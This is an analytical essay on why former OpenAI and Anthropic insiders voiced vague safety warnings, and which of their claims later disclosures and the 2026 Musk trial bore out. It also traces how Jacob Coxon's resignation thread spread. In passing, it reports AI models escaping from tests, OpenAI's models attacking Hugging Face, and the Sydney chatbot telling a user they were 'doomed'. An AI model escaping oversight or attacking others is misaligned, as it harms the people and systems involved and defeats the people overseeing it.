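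Kokotajlo's statements changed less. In April 2024 he said he had quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI). His June statement, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, begins with almost the same sentence. He also told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed. Sharon Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports his estimate, given in August, that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

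Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified alongside Saunders. She said Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. This claim can be checked, but she introduced it as something the press had already reported. Senator Josh Hawley then asked about her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She agreed to elaborate "to the extent that I can without breaching any confidentiality obligations", then described the processes but not what Altman had got wrong.

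The table compares eight former insiders by the four levels of specificity: fear, judgement, checkable claim and documented claim.

| Person | Under the non-disparagement clause? | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Not known | Judgement, with a nearly checkable remark about compute | No fuller account known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | No, refused to sign | Judgement | Judgement; checkable claims about Bing and staff numbers |
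| William Saunders | Probably | No reasons given | Fear and judgement; checkable claims about security and release dates |
| Gretchen Krueger | No | Judgement | No fuller account known |
| Helen Toner | Not known | Judgement, in the board's statement about Altman | Judgement; checkable claims, mostly from press reports |
| Miles Brundage | Left after OpenAI dropped it | Still at OpenAI | Fear and judgement |
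| Rosie Campbell | Left after OpenAI dropped it | Still at OpenAI | Judgement |
| Steven Adler | Left after OpenAI dropped it | Still at OpenAI | Fear, then a documented claim |

Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for it. Campbell, a safety researcher, resigned after he did. Futurism quotes her farewell message, in which she said she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year".

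Adler, another safety researcher, left late that year and wrote in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. His criticism in April was much more precise. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. Adler was happy with the revision overall, but he pointed out that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test models after giving them extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Readers could check this because both versions were public.

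### How many people did the release free?

The release changed the legal position of very few people in the table. Kokotajlo and Krueger had never been under the clause, and Brundage, Campbell and Adler left after OpenAI said it was removing the clause from its standard exit papers. That leaves Saunders, and possibly Leike and Toner. Even Saunders's case is slightly uncertain. He quoted OpenAI's release emails, so he had probably received one, but they began "If you executed the Agreement", and he didn't tell the senators whether he had signed.

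Saunders's circumstances had changed in other ways by September. He was under oath, senators were asking him direct questions, and the press had been covering OpenAI's treatment of its former staff for months. Any of these could have led him to make the claim about security flaws.

Comparing people is more useful than comparing dates. Krueger, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, explained her resignation in a thread on 22 May, the day before the release. Business Insider reports that she shared Leike's concerns and had "additional and overlapping concerns". She listed areas where she wanted OpenAI to improve, including accountability, documentation and policy enforcement, but the list contained no incidents. She wasn't bound by the non-disparagement clause, so it can't explain her vagueness. The same goes for Brundage and Campbell if they left on the new standard terms. Three people are enough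 to show that someone can be vague without the clause, but not how often the clause makes people vaguer.

Other former employees who were under the clause also said fairly little about safety incidents once they were free. Hilton, who disclosed that he had been subject to it until recently, gave a precise account in June 2024 of another OpenAI contract, the one staff signed on joining. Under that contract, staff could have lost vested equity if OpenAI fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality, but the company had since withdrawn that term. He wrote more hypothetically about safety, saying that the teams applying the Preparedness Framework "may have little recourse" if they didn't get enough time. In his June statement, Kokotajlo likewise specified the sixty-day deadline for his equity but described the company's safety failings only in general terms. The contracts were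 in the news and contained no technical secrets, so they were much easier to discuss.

More plausibly, the clause affected whether people criticised OpenAI at all. If so, lifting it should produce more criticism based on public facts, but not necessarily any inside details. Adler's comparison of two published policies fits this well, because someone under the old exit agreement would have had reason to worry about posting it. Saunders's move from "no comment" to testifying against the company fits too.

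A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a strict standard for deciding that the non-disparagement clause had influenced what someone said. The person would have to be in a position of trust and say something bland about OpenAI, and it would later have to emerge that they had withheld something bad because of the clause rather than ordinary confidentiality. None of the eight meets this standard. Saunders comes closest, since he evidently knew about the security flaws when he declined to comment. But the flaws were internal information, so his confidentiality duty would explain his silence just as well.

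The table also has a selection problem, because all eight people in it chose to speak publicly, and people with more to lose may have stayed silent. Sutskever, whose mutual clause the release did not cover, had sat on the company's board and led its safety team. He has stayed silent, and he could have a more detailed account than any of the eight, or little to add.

### Confidentiality duties

Insiders most often attribute their vagueness to the confidentiality duty that still binds them. The signers of the June 2024 open letter, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies they were worried about. Kokotajlo had already said that he was still bound by the duty he accepted when he joined, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* mentions the same restriction when it reports his fear that companies are close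 to AGI. Toner told the Senate that she had confidentiality obligations too. Krueger has said only that she isn't under the non-disparagement agreement, which leaves open what else she may have signed.

Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and later led research at METR, gives more useful testimony because she signed the non-disparagement clause and was later released from it. She ranked confidentiality agreements first among the forces that discourage criticism of AI companies. She thought the clause had probably had some effect on her, but that fear of its financial penalties had never influenced her decisions. She had wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that companies would trust her with confidential information. METR needs that trust to do its work, so her experience may differ from that of someone who has left the field.

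Insiders also have an incentive to blame confidentiality. Someone with nothing damaging to reveal can make a thin warning look weightier by implying that a contract stops them from saying more. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, avoided this when he signed the open letter by writing that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought employees should have a protected right to speak if they ever needed it. So we can't assume that all thirteen signatories were withholding a secret.

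The duty hasn't stopped insiders from sharing some kinds of inside detail, either. OpenAI's exit papers list "staffing" among the things employees must keep confidential, yet Kokotajlo publicly estimated the number of safety staff. Saunders described weaknesses in the company's internal security. Neither claim would help a competitor much in building a model, which may be why the two men felt able to make them.

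Platformer accepted that confidentiality might explain why the June charges seemed so thin, but complained that people who sign such letters have little to say about what safe development would look like. That criticism is fair, and confidentiality is a poor excuse for saying so little. In September, Saunders gave part of an answer when he asked Congress to require outside testing before and after companies release a model.

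### Fear of lawsuits

Even when a contract permits a statement, people may stay silent rather than risk a lawsuit. Hilton warned that employees could still fear "being fired and sued for damages" for disclosing risks, despite the changes OpenAI had made. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, told the Senate hearing that a potential whistleblower faces a rich company alone, and that its lawyers will punish the smallest mistake. She had tried to learn when reporting a problem would break her own non-disclosure agreement, but had found no agency she could call and ask.

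OpenAI's release emails did not remove this fear entirely. Some only promised not to enforce the agreement, which thezvi called very different from revoking it. OpenAI also still controlled equity sales, so a critic could reasonably worry about the next one even with no lawsuit in prospect. CNBC reported that in at least two sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees.

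Six of the thirteen people who signed the open letter withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter contains no confidential information, so those four must have wanted to avoid a reaction to the criticism itself. They probably worried more about being fired than about being sued.

For people who had already left, the evidence is mixed. Barnes thought it would be "totally against OpenAI's interests" to sue someone over reasonable safety criticism. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free, so at least some of the critics had good legal advice. That advice could have made them bolder, but it could also have kept their statements general, because cautious lawyers often advise clients to stick to opinions.

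### Loyalty, and the danger of saying too much

There is little direct evidence that loyalty keeps warnings vague. Kokotajlo ended his June statement by telling his former colleagues that he had "much love and respect" for them. That doesn't show he was protecting anyone, though it would be natural for someone who feels this way to blame "OpenAI" rather than a manager who cut a test short.

Better evidence supports a related motive, the wish to keep colleagues' trust. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, argued that the letter would damage that trust. He wrote that companies had let their staff talk freely about the risk of catastrophe as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to disclose it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said her colleagues had included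 her in discussions about product launches, knowing she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

If Achiam is right about the informal rule, that rule alone would produce vague warnings. A researcher could say publicly that AI might kill everyone without losing their job, but would lose their colleagues' trust by describing last week's failed test. Barnes also listed the companies' informal powers as a reason for silence. Her examples included making life harder for a critic's colleagues or collaborators, which can still worry someone who has left the company.

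Achiam's other objection was that disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company "can be outright dangerous", whatever the motive. The letter's signers partly agreed, writing that people should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily. This danger is a good reason to withhold some details. If Saunders had explained how to get around OpenAI's access controls, he might have helped a thief, and a researcher who finds that a model can help to make a biological weapon shouldn't publish its instructions. But it doesn't justify leaving out how much compute Leike's team received or how many days a safety test lasted. Most of the details missing from these warnings are more like those two than like instructions for a weapon.

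### Fears about the future

Some warnings contain no incident because the speaker is worried about something that hasn't happened, and releasing the speaker from every contract would not supply one. Toner told Hawley that whether OpenAI was doing enough for safety "depends entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they weren't. Saunders said he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI, which it had not yet built. Brundage likewise said that no company was ready for AGI.

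Coxon is the clearest example. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also said he feared that a company under pressure would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". If he had seen such a compromise and his contract forbade him to describe it, he could have declined to answer instead of denying it. So this warning, at least, was probably general because he was predicting something he had not seen, rather than because his contract kept him from giving details.

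His denial is narrow, though. He had been at Anthropic for just four months, and he was talking only about compromises made to stay ahead of rivals. His denial also doesn't cover what Leike or Krueger saw at OpenAI two years earlier.

### No single incident to report

Former employees may also have seen things go wrong without seeing any one event that proves it. A commenter in the thread where Saunders announced his resignation guessed that the agreements hid no "smoking gun", just many subtler problems that added up, which would also explain why the board had removed Altman without pointing to a clear line he had crossed. Another suggested that people might have left over ordinary office politics. A third replied that there was plenty to leak, and that the circumstances of Altman's earlier departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator had stayed secret for years. None offered evidence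 from inside OpenAI, but the first guess fits what Toner later told the Senate.

Hawley read Toner a passage from Altman's testimony saying that OpenAI tests its systems extensively and brings in outside experts before releasing them, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said it was possible to describe the company's activities that way, and that the real question was "how much is enough". She worried about whether safety teams join a project at the start or get a nearly finished product a couple of weeks before launch. If that is the problem, a former employee who complains that safety has a low priority may be describing it about as accurately as they can.

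OpenAI's leaders were hardly more specific when they answered Leike, though they had no exit agreement to worry about. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that "we're not sure yet when we'll reach our safety bar for releases". They didn't say in that passage where the bar was. Arguments about a company's priorities tend to be general on both sides.

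Insiders who had a specific event to describe often described it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired from the Superalignment team, gave a detailed account of his dismissal in June 2024. He said he wrote a memo about the company's weak protection against espionage, shared it with the board after a major security incident, and got a warning from HR for doing so. He also said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. He had refused to sign the exit papers, giving up equity worth close to $1 million.

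Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years, is another example. In a New York Times interview highlighted by Fortune (2024), he argued that the company broke the law by training its models on copyrighted data. He could name a specific practice and a law he believed it broke. Toner pointed out at the hearing that many worrying practices in AI are not illegal, so a safety researcher usually has no such law to cite.

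These cases make it somewhat more likely that Leike, Krueger and Campbell had no comparably clear incident to report. But Aschenbrenner was describing what the company did to him, and Balaji's objection didn't depend on a secret safety test. Someone who had seen a dangerous model fail such a test would find it much harder to say so without breaching confidentiality.

A claim of gradual decline can still be checkable if the speaker has figures for it. Kokotajlo's estimate that safety staff fell from 30 to 16 turned a general complaint about priorities into something a reporter could investigate. Leike could have done the same with his team's share of compute. A confidentiality duty is a good explanation for why he didn't, because he ran the team and must have known the number at least roughly. More junior employees may never have had the figures. One former OpenAI employee told a journalist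 in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that even staff struggled to find out what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises and who was responsible for them.

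## When details came out, did they bear the warnings out?

Leike did not say how much compute his team had received. On 21 May 2024, four days after his thread, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team had never received close to the share OpenAI had promised it. Over the next two years, more details came from reporters, Microsoft and witnesses in a lawsuit. The general complaint that safety came second at OpenAI can be checked against these details, which support some parts of it much better than others.

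### The promised fifth of the compute

About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter and had always given the team far less than a fifth. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

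Five sources backed Leike's account and said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman and lost his influence in the company. One source, however, said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike's phrase "taken a backseat" suggests a decline, but if this source is right, the research never had the priority that OpenAI had advertised.

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to count it. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the 20 in the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so it had not yet fallen behind the slowest of these schedules.

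Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's compute at between 1 and 2 percent, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

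The pledged 20 percent was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the New Yorker's 1 or 2 percent appears to be a share of a later total, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. If the total had grown from 100 units to 400, the team was getting 4 to 8 units a year. That is far below the pledge if it meant 20 units every year, but about right if it meant 20 units spread over four years, or 5 a year.

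So on some readings of the pledge, the numbers alone don't prove that OpenAI broke it. Murati's reported answer to Leike is more damaging. According to the New Yorker, when he complained, she told him to stop pressing the point because the pledge had never been realistic. If she had thought OpenAI was on schedule, she would have said so. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

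Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may overlap, and Leike could be in both groups, so they may not be ten independent witnesses. Still, the shortage is now well established, and OpenAI could have refuted it in May 2024 by telling Kahn the team's share.

### Nine days for GPT-4o

OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, the week Leike resigned. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had hurried the model's safety testing. Sources told Fortune that staff had just nine days to do it.

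When The Verge wrote about safety complaints at OpenAI that month, in an article copied by TechYes, a spokesperson replied that the company was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems". Platformer had quoted almost the same sentence in June, when OpenAI was responding to Kokotajlo and the open letter. The reply was general enough to use for both complaints, so it didn't address the facts of either, and it is as hard to check as Leike's line about shiny products.

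The nine-day figure can be checked, but it's hard to interpret. OpenAI had promised a share of compute, but none of these reports mentions a promised minimum number of days. Nine days might be plenty for automated tests but much too short for outside specialists who need to learn a model's weaknesses. To show that OpenAI skipped tests, an insider would need lists of the tests it had planned and those it finished.

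The Financial Times later reported, in April 2025, that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, which gives some idea of what was normal. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions weren't "very fair". The spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's revised safety policy, which doesn't show how long OpenAI had tested any particular model.

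Outsiders can check much more easily whether a company has published a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one that same week, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable). Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing its safety report, which did call it a frontier model. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. This is decent evidence that companies put releases ahead of safety paperwork, and it doesn't rely on anonymous sources. It is less certain how much testing the companies did in private.

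### The test in India

Kokotajlo claimed that Microsoft had put an inadequately tested GPT-4 into Bing. In June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the company had not used GPT-4 in its tests in India. Microsoft later confirmed that it had, which made Kokotajlo's claim more credible than it had seemed in June.

Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, dates this reversal to after the New Yorker article of April 2026. It may have come sooner, because Toner was already describing the launch as fact in her Senate testimony in September 2024. A reader who believed Microsoft's flat denial in June 2024 would have trusted Kokotajlo less, even though his claim, hedged as what "some employees believed," was substantially right.

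Traces of the test had been public since 2022. Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, which had told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Readers of the forum couldn't tell which model Sydney ran on or whether anyone had approved the test.

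The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was responsible for reviewing and approving powerful models before release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them on GPT-4. That could be literally true even if an early version had already reached users in India. Microsoft has confirmed the test in India, but the claim that it went ahead without approval comes from Toner and the New Yorker's reporting.

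It is less clear how much of this counts against OpenAI. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The complaint against OpenAI is mostly about how it handled the matter afterwards. As board member Tasha McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the matter was "just kind of completely ignored".

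Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders about the test at the time. If Altman still didn't know about it when he briefed the board, he wasn't hiding it. At least one OpenAI employee knew by then, though.

### Sutskever's 52 pages

Sutskever never joined the public critics, but he had to answer questions in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he describes a 52-page memo he wrote for OpenAI's independent directors before they removed Altman. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives, and setting them against each other. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

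The memo included names, episodes and screenshots, and was far more detailed than any departing researcher's public statement. Sutskever also addressed it to people who could have checked it. But when OpenAI's lawyer went through it with him, it emerged that Sutskever had checked very little of it himself. Most of the screenshots, possibly all, came from Murati.

Sutskever had written, for example, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati told him this after a conversation with Lightcap, whom he never asked about it. He had also written that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. Murati had told him that too, and he never asked Brockman about it. When the lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

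One section of the memo dealt directly with safety, accusing Altman of lying about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. He had once thought he knew Altman's position on this, but now realized he had only heard about it from someone else. He hadn't changed his view of Altman, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

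If one colleague supplied nearly all of the dozens of examples in a memo, those examples depend on that colleague's accuracy. Farrow and Marantz also read notes that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had made about Altman while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz found no single document that proved the case.

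Murati has since testified about GPT-4 Turbo herself, so this part of the account no longer relies on Sutskever's second-hand version. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. TokenFeed, a much weaker source, adds that she contacted Kwon and had the board review the model anyway.

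If that is right, a manager was dishonest about a safety review that still took place. In a worse version, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. According to a Business Insider article, which Sarkari Forms reposted as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley described a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. That account seems to merge two episodes, because the Sydney complaints from India date from 2022 and involved an early GPT-4. People who remember only that "OpenAI skipped a safety review in India" have combined Microsoft's conduct with Altman's.

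Sutskever's testimony also weakens Salib's argument that Sutskever's resignation was a sign OpenAI had abandoned safety. Sutskever said under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company. He may have been tactful, since he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

### What witnesses added at the trial

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the organization's charitable mission went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026. A trial is a useful test of vague warnings because witnesses have to answer specific questions, and even OpenAI's old exit agreement allowed people to obey a court order. However, the lawyers kept some of the evidence confidential.

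Campbell, who had left OpenAI with a farewell message about unsettling "shifts", testified about some of them. OpenAI had two long-term safety teams when she joined and later closed both. About half of her team left the company rather than take other jobs there. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

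Those details support Campbell's earlier complaint. They are less dramatic than a listener might have imagined in 2024, because the reports of her testimony mention no failed test or dangerous model. OpenAI could reply that it had moved safety staff to other teams, which isn't the same as ending their work. But Campbell said she couldn't find a role that let her continue the work she cared about.

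She also said that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety. She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. So her evidence supports the claim that OpenAI moved away from safety work, but not the claim that it was worse than its competitors.

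Former board members mostly talked about Altman's honesty. McCauley said she and her colleagues had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what he told them. Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive, but that she had wanted him to stay because she thought the company might fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with them.

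Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Several of his critics had interests of their own. Musk runs a competitor, Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies, and Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Murati's account is the most persuasive of the critics' accounts because she criticised Altman while admitting she had wanted him to stay.

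After Altman's return, the new board hired a law firm to investigate his removal. The investigation might have resolved some of this, but according to Tech Brew it produced no written report, so the public has nothing to compare with Sutskever's memo.

None of this testimony could settle how dangerous AI is. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The lack of testimony about a dangerous model is therefore not evidence that nobody had seen one, and a verdict for either side on OpenAI's charitable obligations would not settle that question.

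### Careless, dishonest or dangerous

A company can neglect its safety procedures without its managers lying about it, and a manager can lie about the safety review of a harmless model. The details therefore support different criticisms of OpenAI, though people often cite them all to show that the insiders were right. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, made a similar point in court, saying that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

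| Case | Was safety work neglected? | Did a manager or company mislead people? | Was the AI catastrophically dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute pledge | Yes, on most readings of the pledge | Possibly, if leaders knew it was unrealistic when they made it | No evidence |
| GPT-4o testing | Probably hurried, but no public list of missed tests | Not shown | No evidence |
| Test in India | Yes, by Microsoft, if it lacked approval | Microsoft's denial was false; Altman's part is disputed | Disturbing replies, but no evidence of catastrophic danger |
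| GPT-4 Turbo | Accounts conflict | Yes, according to Murati's sworn testimony | No evidence |
| Closure of safety teams | OpenAI closed them but reassigned staff | Not shown | No evidence |

The last column doesn't show that the insiders were wrong to worry. Most of them feared systems that nobody had built yet, and a hurried test of GPT-4o can't show what a much more capable model would do. But the hurry can be evidence of the company's habits, which is a reason to worry about how it will handle that later model.

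Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company's future model could cause a catastrophe if released. Suppose also that a careful company would miss the danger one time in five, and a careless one three times in five. The risk is then 2 percent with the careful company and 6 percent with the careless one. If the chance that the model is dangerous is only 0.1 percent, the risks are 0.02 and 0.06 percent. Learning that the company is careless rather than careful triples our estimate of the risk in both cases, but we still can't tell from that whether the risk was large or tiny to begin with.

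OpenAI may become more careful as its models become more dangerous. Altman and Brockman said something like this in their answer to Leike, writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". That is a reasonable policy, and following it would make the company's habits from 2022 to 2024 a poorer guide to its future behavior. But the compute pledge gives reason to doubt that OpenAI will follow it, because the company made that pledge specifically to prepare for more dangerous systems.

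Some of the warnings made in 2024 still can't be checked. OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) summarizes the insiders' estimate as up to a 70 percent chance of catastrophic or extinction-level harm. The absence of a catastrophe since then is only weak evidence against that estimate. Suppose someone gave a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within 50 years, with every year equally likely. After two and a half years without one, they should lower their estimate only to about 69 percent. If the period were ten years instead, they should lower it to about 64 percent.

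The details about compute or testing couldn't confirm a figure like that either. Kokotajlo was right about Bing, so it is reasonable to trust him more on what happened inside a company, but this is much weaker evidence that he can forecast the fate of humanity.

### The claims that nobody remembers

These cases are also a poor basis for judging insiders, because they are the ones in which details came out. Allegations make the news again when they are confirmed, but usually disappear when no reporter can confirm them. Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light* (2025) covered a collection of complaints about OpenAI compiled by watchdog groups. Such a collection is useful for finding evidence, but it can't show how often complaints about AI companies turn out to be true.

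The public record can make insiders look much more accurate than they were, because it is hard to prove that something never happened inside a private company. Suppose insiders make 40 allegations, of which 10 are true and 30 are false. Reporters confirm 6 of the true ones but disprove only 3 of the false ones. The insiders were right in 6 of the 9 settled cases, or two thirds, although only a quarter of all their allegations were true.

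Confidentiality can also lead people to mistake true allegations for false ones. Four of the true allegations in this example are never confirmed, and a company can make a true one look false by denying it. Microsoft's denial made Kokotajlo's claim look false for a while.

It is fairer to list the claims before looking at how they turned out. In 2024, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders made five fairly specific claims about safety between them:

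- Leike's team struggled for compute. Several colleagues have confirmed this.
- Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft has confirmed the test, and the lack of approval is well supported.
- OpenAI often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do. The reports about GPT-4o fit this, but they cover one launch.
- The number of people working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to about 16. The closure of two teams fits this, but doesn't confirm the numbers.
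- Hundreds of engineers could have got around OpenAI's access controls. Only someone with the company's security records could check this.

Two of the five claims have held up well, two have partial support and one is still unsettled. That is a good record for these three people, but five claims are too few to say much about insiders in general. People who choose to speak publicly may also be unusually sure of their facts.

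Leike's "shiny products" line can't go on the list, because it is hard to say what would have refuted it. Even if Kahn had found that the team received its full fifth of the compute, Leike's supporters could have pointed to the hurried testing of GPT-4o or, if that testing had been slow and thorough, to the closure of the safety teams.

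## Why did Coxon's warning spread when earlier ones did not?

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026 is about as hard to check as Leike's, but many more people saw it. In seven posts on X, Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic that day after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself further.

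He added that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. He wrote that many OpenAI staff had not understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to get there first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

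Most of the thread expresses fear and judgement. It names no executive, gives no probability and describes no safety test or internal document. The only event it mentions, an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face, was already public. However, other researchers can confirm or deny its claim about what AI researchers believe by stating their own views.

Coxon was also not especially well placed to judge Anthropic. He told Mills he had worked there for four months, but critics said six weeks, and the Daily Caller reported that he joined in July. If he did join in July, he was more than three and a half months away from his equity starting to vest, not the two months he described. Whichever account is right, he had spent most of the three years at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, so he would have heard what colleagues feared but had less reason to sit in on safety reviews.

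### The size of the gap

Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By 13 September, its first post had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That view count is about 28 times the 6.1 million that Leike's thread had drawn. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's Safeguards Research team in February 2026, got roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours.

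These numbers measure only reach. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views, and a viewer may not have agreed with the post or even finished reading it. X may also have changed how it recommends posts since 2024, which would make the comparison with Leike less reliable. The comparison with Sharma is more reliable because he posted only seven months before Coxon.

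Seniority can't explain the difference. Sharma had led a safety team at Anthropic, and Leike had co-led one at OpenAI. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball found it odd that Coxon, a "junior researcher", had set off such a debate.

Coxon's viewers reposted him less often than Sharma's did, at about one repost per 1,000 views compared with about five. A post's repost rate probably falls somewhat as it spreads, because the people keenest to share it already follow the subject and see it early. Still, Coxon's lead in views seems to have come from more people seeing each repost, or finding the thread through news stories and X's recommendations.

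### What came early enough to matter

Commentators have given several reasons why the warning spread: that colleagues still in their jobs agreed with Coxon, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agreed too, that AI models had escaped from tests over the summer, that Coxon had given up equity, that he was blunt about extinction, and that he had arranged press coverage in advance. The order of events can test some of these explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect.

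Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon on X, as did the Anthropic safety researchers Joe Benton and Samuel Marks. Each X post's ID number encodes the time it was posted, so the links in Lichtenberg's article show how quickly each of them replied. The early view counts come from Mills, Harding (*Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits*) and Forlini (2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*).

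| Time | Event | Views of Coxon's first post |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes before the thread | The Wall Street Journal publishes an exclusive quoting Coxon | None |
| Within 15 minutes of the thread | Three accounts that cover AI policy share it | Not known |
| 83 minutes after | Hubinger agrees | Not known |
| 3½ hours after | Benton agrees | Not known |
| Just over 6 hours after | Marks agrees | Not known |
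| Next morning | No new event | 86 million |
| 23 hours after | News appears of the equity Coxon gave up | 115 million |
| 10 September, afternoon | No new event | 150 million |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay on slowing down | At least 150 million |
| 13 September | Amodei tells CNN that he mostly agrees | 169 million |

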